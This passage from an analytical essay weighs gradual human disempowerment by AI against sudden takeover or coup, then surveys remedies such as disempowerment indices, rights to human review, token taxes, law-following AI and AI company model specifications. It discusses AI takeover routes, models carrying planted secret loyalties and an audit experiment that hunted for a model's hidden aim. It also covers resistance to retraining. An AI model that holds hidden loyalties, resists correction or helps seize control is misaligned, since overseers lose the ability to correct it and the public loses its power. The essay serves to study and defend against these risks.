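This overlap makes it hard to say how common each route is. Imagine 100 possible futures in which people permanently lose control. In 10 they lose it only gradually, in 30 a sudden takeover or coup succeeds without help from earlier changes, and in 60 a gradual loss makes a later takeover or coup possible. Someone who classified these futures by their last step would attribute 90 to a takeover or coup, while someone who counted those in which a gradual loss was necessary would get 70. Both would be right, and a survey that didn't specify the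 method would mix the two kinds of answer.

### Is this the main danger?

The evidence doesn't support calling gradual disempowerment the main danger if the term means that every human, including presidents and chief executives, loses control of AI systems that do what their operators want. Davidson's critics have shown how leaders might fail to cooperate, but not that they probably would. His tenfold figure is a guess, but no survey supports reversing it, and the few people at the top would have unusually good information and strong reasons to protect themselves.

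A broader claim is easier to defend: most people are more likely to lose their influence permanently to a few leaders, or to AI systems they came to depend on, than to AI that seizes control without help from leaders or earlier dependence. This is a reasonable view for someone who expects alignment to succeed, but anyone who expects it to fail has good reason to fear a takeover more. Because the broader claim also covers coups and takeovers that earlier dependence made possible, it can't support the idea that the danger lies in gradual change instead of a seizure of power.

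Public resistance makes both versions less likely, though nobody has measured by how much. It would probably be most effective in the early stages, when people can still withhold their work and officials still respect their votes. Davidson may be right that people will understand the problem better once it has begun, but they would then have less power to act on what they learned.

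## What could keep decisions in human hands

People who want to keep their influence also need something specific to demand. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that no one had "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Researchers and legislators have since made many partial proposals, each aimed at one way of losing influence, but few have been properly tried. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove a safeguard once it became inconvenient, and that badly executed plans could backfire. But it points out that most powerful people have a reason to help, since they might otherwise lose out to their rivals.

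### Measuring who still has influence

A gradual loss of human influence is easier to stop if someone is measuring it. Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with Jan Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the index is meant to turn claims about lost influence into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters can put probabilities on. Metaculus lists indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment.

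Duvenaud explained why good questions are hard to find. A fall in sexually transmitted diseases, for example, could mean that people had become too isolated to meet or that medicine had improved. People would also try to manipulate any measure that affected who got what. If the index tracked whether humans received more than 10% of world income, human-AI hybrids might campaign to count as human. The figures could also look good until very late, just as a turkey's life looks good while the farmer is fattening it.

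Figures on AI use aren't enough to tell whether people are losing power, because the same use can strengthen one person and weaken another. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests adding interviews and checking whether people can predict what a system will do, since having control of a system doesn't make someone powerful if they don't know what its controls do. The post also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, though a commenter replied that reviewers may notice an error and still say nothing for fear of liability.

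*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, proposes a more exact method. The method is based on "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. It measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

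On a planning committee of five councillors that decides by majority vote, any three can settle a case. There are ten possible coalitions of three, all of them human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, people still hold the majority, but only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human. If AI systems take a third seat, they can settle every case without the two remaining councillors.

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the loss of agency ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be one person, so the method can detect a dictatorship as well as a power shift to AI. They also describe a danger that a simple count of votes would not reveal, in which AI controls the agenda. If software chose which sites reached the committee, five human councillors would still have all ten minimal coalitions but much less say over what got built.

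A single score for human agency would hide how influence is distributed. Sienicki and Sienicki, who use a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence), acknowledge this limitation. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has some say or one where half the people have all of it.

Sahoo proposes a four-part index for culture: how much widely seen work people create, how much of the selection they do, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. If any part fell sharply within a year, an official review would require the companies to justify their systems. Citizens chosen by lot would set the standards, and regulators would have to follow them. This would give the public real authority, but it would also give a public body power over what people may read and watch. A government that controlled the selection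 of citizens could use that power for censorship.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* is still a concept. It would combine several measures of who holds power over AI, and experts would choose the details. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, aims to collect indicators from the economy, culture and government. These indicators would measure AI's influence, which can grow without people losing theirs.

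Forecasts could give a warning before any index fell. Duvenaud and several colleagues are training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930, and testing how well they predict the headlines of 1940. Methods that work on the past could then help people predict the effects of a policy today. However, text from later years keeps getting into the training data, and Duvenaud expects the future to be harder to predict than the past because events are speeding up.

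### Rights to reverse a decision, and jobs reserved for people

A right of appeal would let a human change a decision that had been delegated to an AI system. European law already includes such a right. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. When the regulation allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person has the right to demand human intervention, to give their side and to contest the result.

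An obvious way to get around limits on automated decisions is to have an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank that does so can't avoid the limits just because an officer signed the letter. But each customer still has to know her rights and complain.

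The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's position more directly by requiring makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and override or stop them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for many uses.

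Governments could also reserve some decisions entirely for people. Illinois has barred AI from conducting psychotherapy since August 2025. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can easily check what the other's commanders rely on. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Reserving a job for people means it is done less well wherever AI is better at it, so the case is strongest for decisions that people must be able to accept as legitimate or undo later.

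Duvenaud doubts that such promises would survive competition. He told Wiblin that politicians will keep offering voters "humans in the loop", but that the policies will be so ineffective that governments won't carry them out. This objection is more serious for armies and exporters than for courts and benefits offices.

Reserving an office for a human also does little good if that person can no longer do the work. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise and records they would need. There is a modest precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because relying too much on autopilot can erode their skills. A tax office could similarly process a few thousand returns without AI each year and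 record the time taken and the number of mistakes.

### Token taxes and public ownership

Economic remedies try to keep money flowing to the public after wages shrink. AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, set as a percentage of the customer's bill. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without AI companies or large data centres would benefit too. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would pay.

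Tokens are hard to count because a company might under-report them, secretly run a cheaper model, or use hidden reasoning that the auditor can't see. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model keep its own count. If that proved unreliable, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use of that kind of model, an idea they take from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. They concede that reliable outside counts and standard rates are unsolved problems, so a tax introduced now would depend on the intrusive inspections.

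Businesses could also avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on their own chips. The paper suggests an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that can prove how it is being used. These measures would help enforce the tax, but would also give governments a detailed record of who was running powerful AI.

A more basic problem is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. On a plain reading, an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would pay no tax on the tokens used to process claims. If households spent £2 billion a year on AI and businesses spent £50 billion, a 10% tax on households' use would raise £200 million, while the same tax on all use would raise £5.2 billion. The narrower tax may distort the economy less, but it does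 little to remove the incentive to replace workers, which is one of the paper's reasons for taxing AI.

Irwin and colleagues also compare their proposal with a tax on computing operations. If a model became able to write the same website with half as many operations, a tax on operations would fall by half, while the number of tokens would stay the same. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also fall if competition forced the company to pass the saving on to customers.

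Powerful countries might block the tax. When European countries taxed large digital companies, the United States threatened tariffs, and Canada abandoned a similar tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues answer that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than a single country, and point out that the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. They also concede that a consumption tax suits an economy in which people still do most of the consuming, and that governments would later have to tax AI capital itself if AI systems came to produce and consume most things.

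Even a successful token tax would protect people's income better than their influence, because the government would still get the money from AI companies rather than from workers. Public ownership protects influence better if the law makes it hard to undo. Alaska's constitution protects its oil fund but not the yearly dividend, so the governor could cut the payments. A country starting an AI fund could protect both the fund and the dividend, or give each citizen shares that the state couldn't take back.

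Ownership might still lose its value. Duvenaud noted that English aristocrats owned the land and could see industry coming, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. A public fund would therefore need to hold a broad range of assets, including the companies that do well later. He also mentioned a project called Workshop Labs, whose goal is for people to create and own digital copies of their expertise. This could keep AI dependent on people's knowledge for longer, but a copy would lose its value once general models matched its owner's expertise.

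### AI that puts the law before its operator

When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, some soldiers held back, which gave lawmakers time to revoke it. Law-following AI is meant to provide the same protection after machines replace soldiers. Developers would train a system to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including a head of government, and an outside body would check that they had done so. Legislatures could require this of any AI the state buys.

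Getting an automated army to refuse illegal orders is much harder when the law is unclear. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove President Yoon from office for declaring martial law, but an automated army would have had to respond on the night he declared it. Its designers could instead give it a short list of orders to refuse, such as blocking a legislature from meeting or firing on peaceful protesters. A leader who had time could still get a friendly legislature to change the law, or have the system retrained. Conversely, a system that acted on its own broad reading of the constitution could prevent an elected government from governing.

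Requiring approval from several parties would make retraining harder to abuse. The United States has a similar rule for nuclear missiles. The president alone can order their use, but more than one officer must act to launch them. For military AI, a change to the system's instructions might need consent from the defence ministry, a committee that includes the opposition, and a judge. This protects the public only if no single leader can appoint all the approvers and they understand what they are approving. In a fast war, commanders would press for emergency exceptions, which could become the normal procedure.

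Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each supplier had a 10% chance of having planted a secret loyalty, a system from a single supplier would have a 10% chance of being compromised. With four independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised would rise to about 34%, but the chance that three or more are would be about 0.4%. Using more suppliers therefore lowers the risk of a coup that needs most of the forces, but raises the risk if one compromised unit is enough. The benefit also shrinks if the suppliers copy one another's models.

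They would also share the strongest AI systems with several institutions. A parliamentary committee with the same model as the finance ministry could check the ministry's forecasts, and an opposition party could search a thousand-page bill for new emergency powers. Legislatures can fund this access from their own budgets. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that it would give staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, but this is an ordinary office assistant, far short of what the executive and the laboratories use internally. If the same company supplied both the government and those checking it, a hidden loyalty in its models could affect both.

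Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in AI models. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported giving a model a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, did not. The experiment suggests that audits can work and that auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has. It didn't test a loyalty that a determined insider, helped by very capable AI, had designed to survive an audit.

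### Public checks on AI companies

A law could require the laboratories to admit people their executives can't fire. In the United States, three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced AI evaluated, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

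| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, also covering models used only internally |

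The SAFE AI Act matters most for human agency. Testing a model before a company uses it internally would reduce the danger of an executive secretly relying on a system nobody else has seen. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended. But most of these measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

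Passing any of them will be difficult. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. The FRONTIER Act has also changed sponsors and content. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. That version's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

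Companies are also trying to shape the rules. Anthropic circulated its own draft law, which a spokesperson told AFP would require testing, public reporting, independent evaluation and strong security (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, New Vision, 2026). Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a law can require a company to test a model without letting anyone stop its release.

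The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. The White House task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This adds a deadline to the companies' voluntary White House commitment, but how much the auditors can achieve will depend on what they are allowed to inspect.

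The EU already has binding rules for general AI models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI and some social scoring. But the duties for general models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a system that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

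Competition law could keep alternatives available, so that hospitals and governments can leave an AI supplier. Regulators can block mergers between leading laboratories, or stop a cloud company from denying chips to its rivals. However, the same law discourages rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to slow AI development could look like such a restriction. Legislators who want both competition and slower development would have to write an exception for safety agreements, narrow enough that companies couldn't use it to divide the market.

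### What the companies tell their own models

AI companies also write documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has always required, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

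Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including by resisting retraining. Claude may refuse to take part in a coup, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage the people responsible for correcting it. This makes sense while nobody can be sure a model's values are right, but it also means the protection offered by Claude's refusal depends on who controls the retraining. The constitution covers Anthropic's main general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

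In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. In a 2025 version, OpenAI had already said it wouldn't allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Doing what a user wants usually supports her agency, but it could reduce other people's when the user is a ruler, so protecting them depends heavily on how firm the boundaries are.

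Both companies can rewrite these documents without public consent, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Duvenaud thinks governments will eventually fight over what the documents say, and he would like people to treat them as seriously as national constitutions. A legislature could help bring that about by requiring companies to publish every version, including those for military customers, and to let auditors check that the model in use matches the published text.

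### Central control or wide access

These remedies conflict on a central question, which is how many organisations should have powerful AI. Having fewer makes it easier to prevent misuse and a takeover, but leaves power with whoever runs them. If each organisation had a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster through theft, misuse or loss of control, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 3% with three organisations and 39% with fifty. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that a smaller group wouldn't be more reckless. It also leaves out the risk that one of the three uses its position to take over.

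Supporters of central control reply that a central project can include checks. Several governments could appoint its directors, rivals could send inspectors, and no one person could command its AI alone. Without close competitors, it could also move slowly. But the people in charge might abolish these checks once they no longer needed anyone's permission, and by then nobody outside the project would have comparable AI.

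Those who favour wide access can point to Cotra's argument that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. But defence can be harder than attack. A hospital may take weeks to fix a software flaw that an attacker can exploit within minutes, and there may be no quick defence against a biological weapon. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several institutions access to the strongest AI systems while the developer keeps the model files secure and watches for misuse. This would give courts and legislatures more power without releasing the models to everyone, including criminals. But the developer could still cut these institutions off, so they would need a legal right to access and preferably a second supplier.

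Separating the power to stop an AI system from the power to use it also helps. A regulator that can block a dangerous model but runs no powerful AI is less of a threat than a national laboratory that controls the only powerful AI. The congressional proposals would mostly give the government only the power to block models. But the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could still block a critic's model while approving an ally's. Published reasons and a quick appeal to an independent court would limit this abuse, though they would cause some delay when a model really was dangerous.

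The most centralised proposal would leave no person in charge. In the interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin recalled Carl Shulman's idea that the United States and China could jointly inspect an AI system, confirm that it had no secret loyalties, and give it enough military power to enforce an agreement between them indefinitely. Duvenaud supports developing better ways to make and verify agreements, but warned that AI systems might use them more easily than people can. The system Shulman proposed could end a dangerous race, but it could also enforce a bad agreement forever unless the two countries gave the agreement an expiry date and kept enough power of their own to enforce that date.
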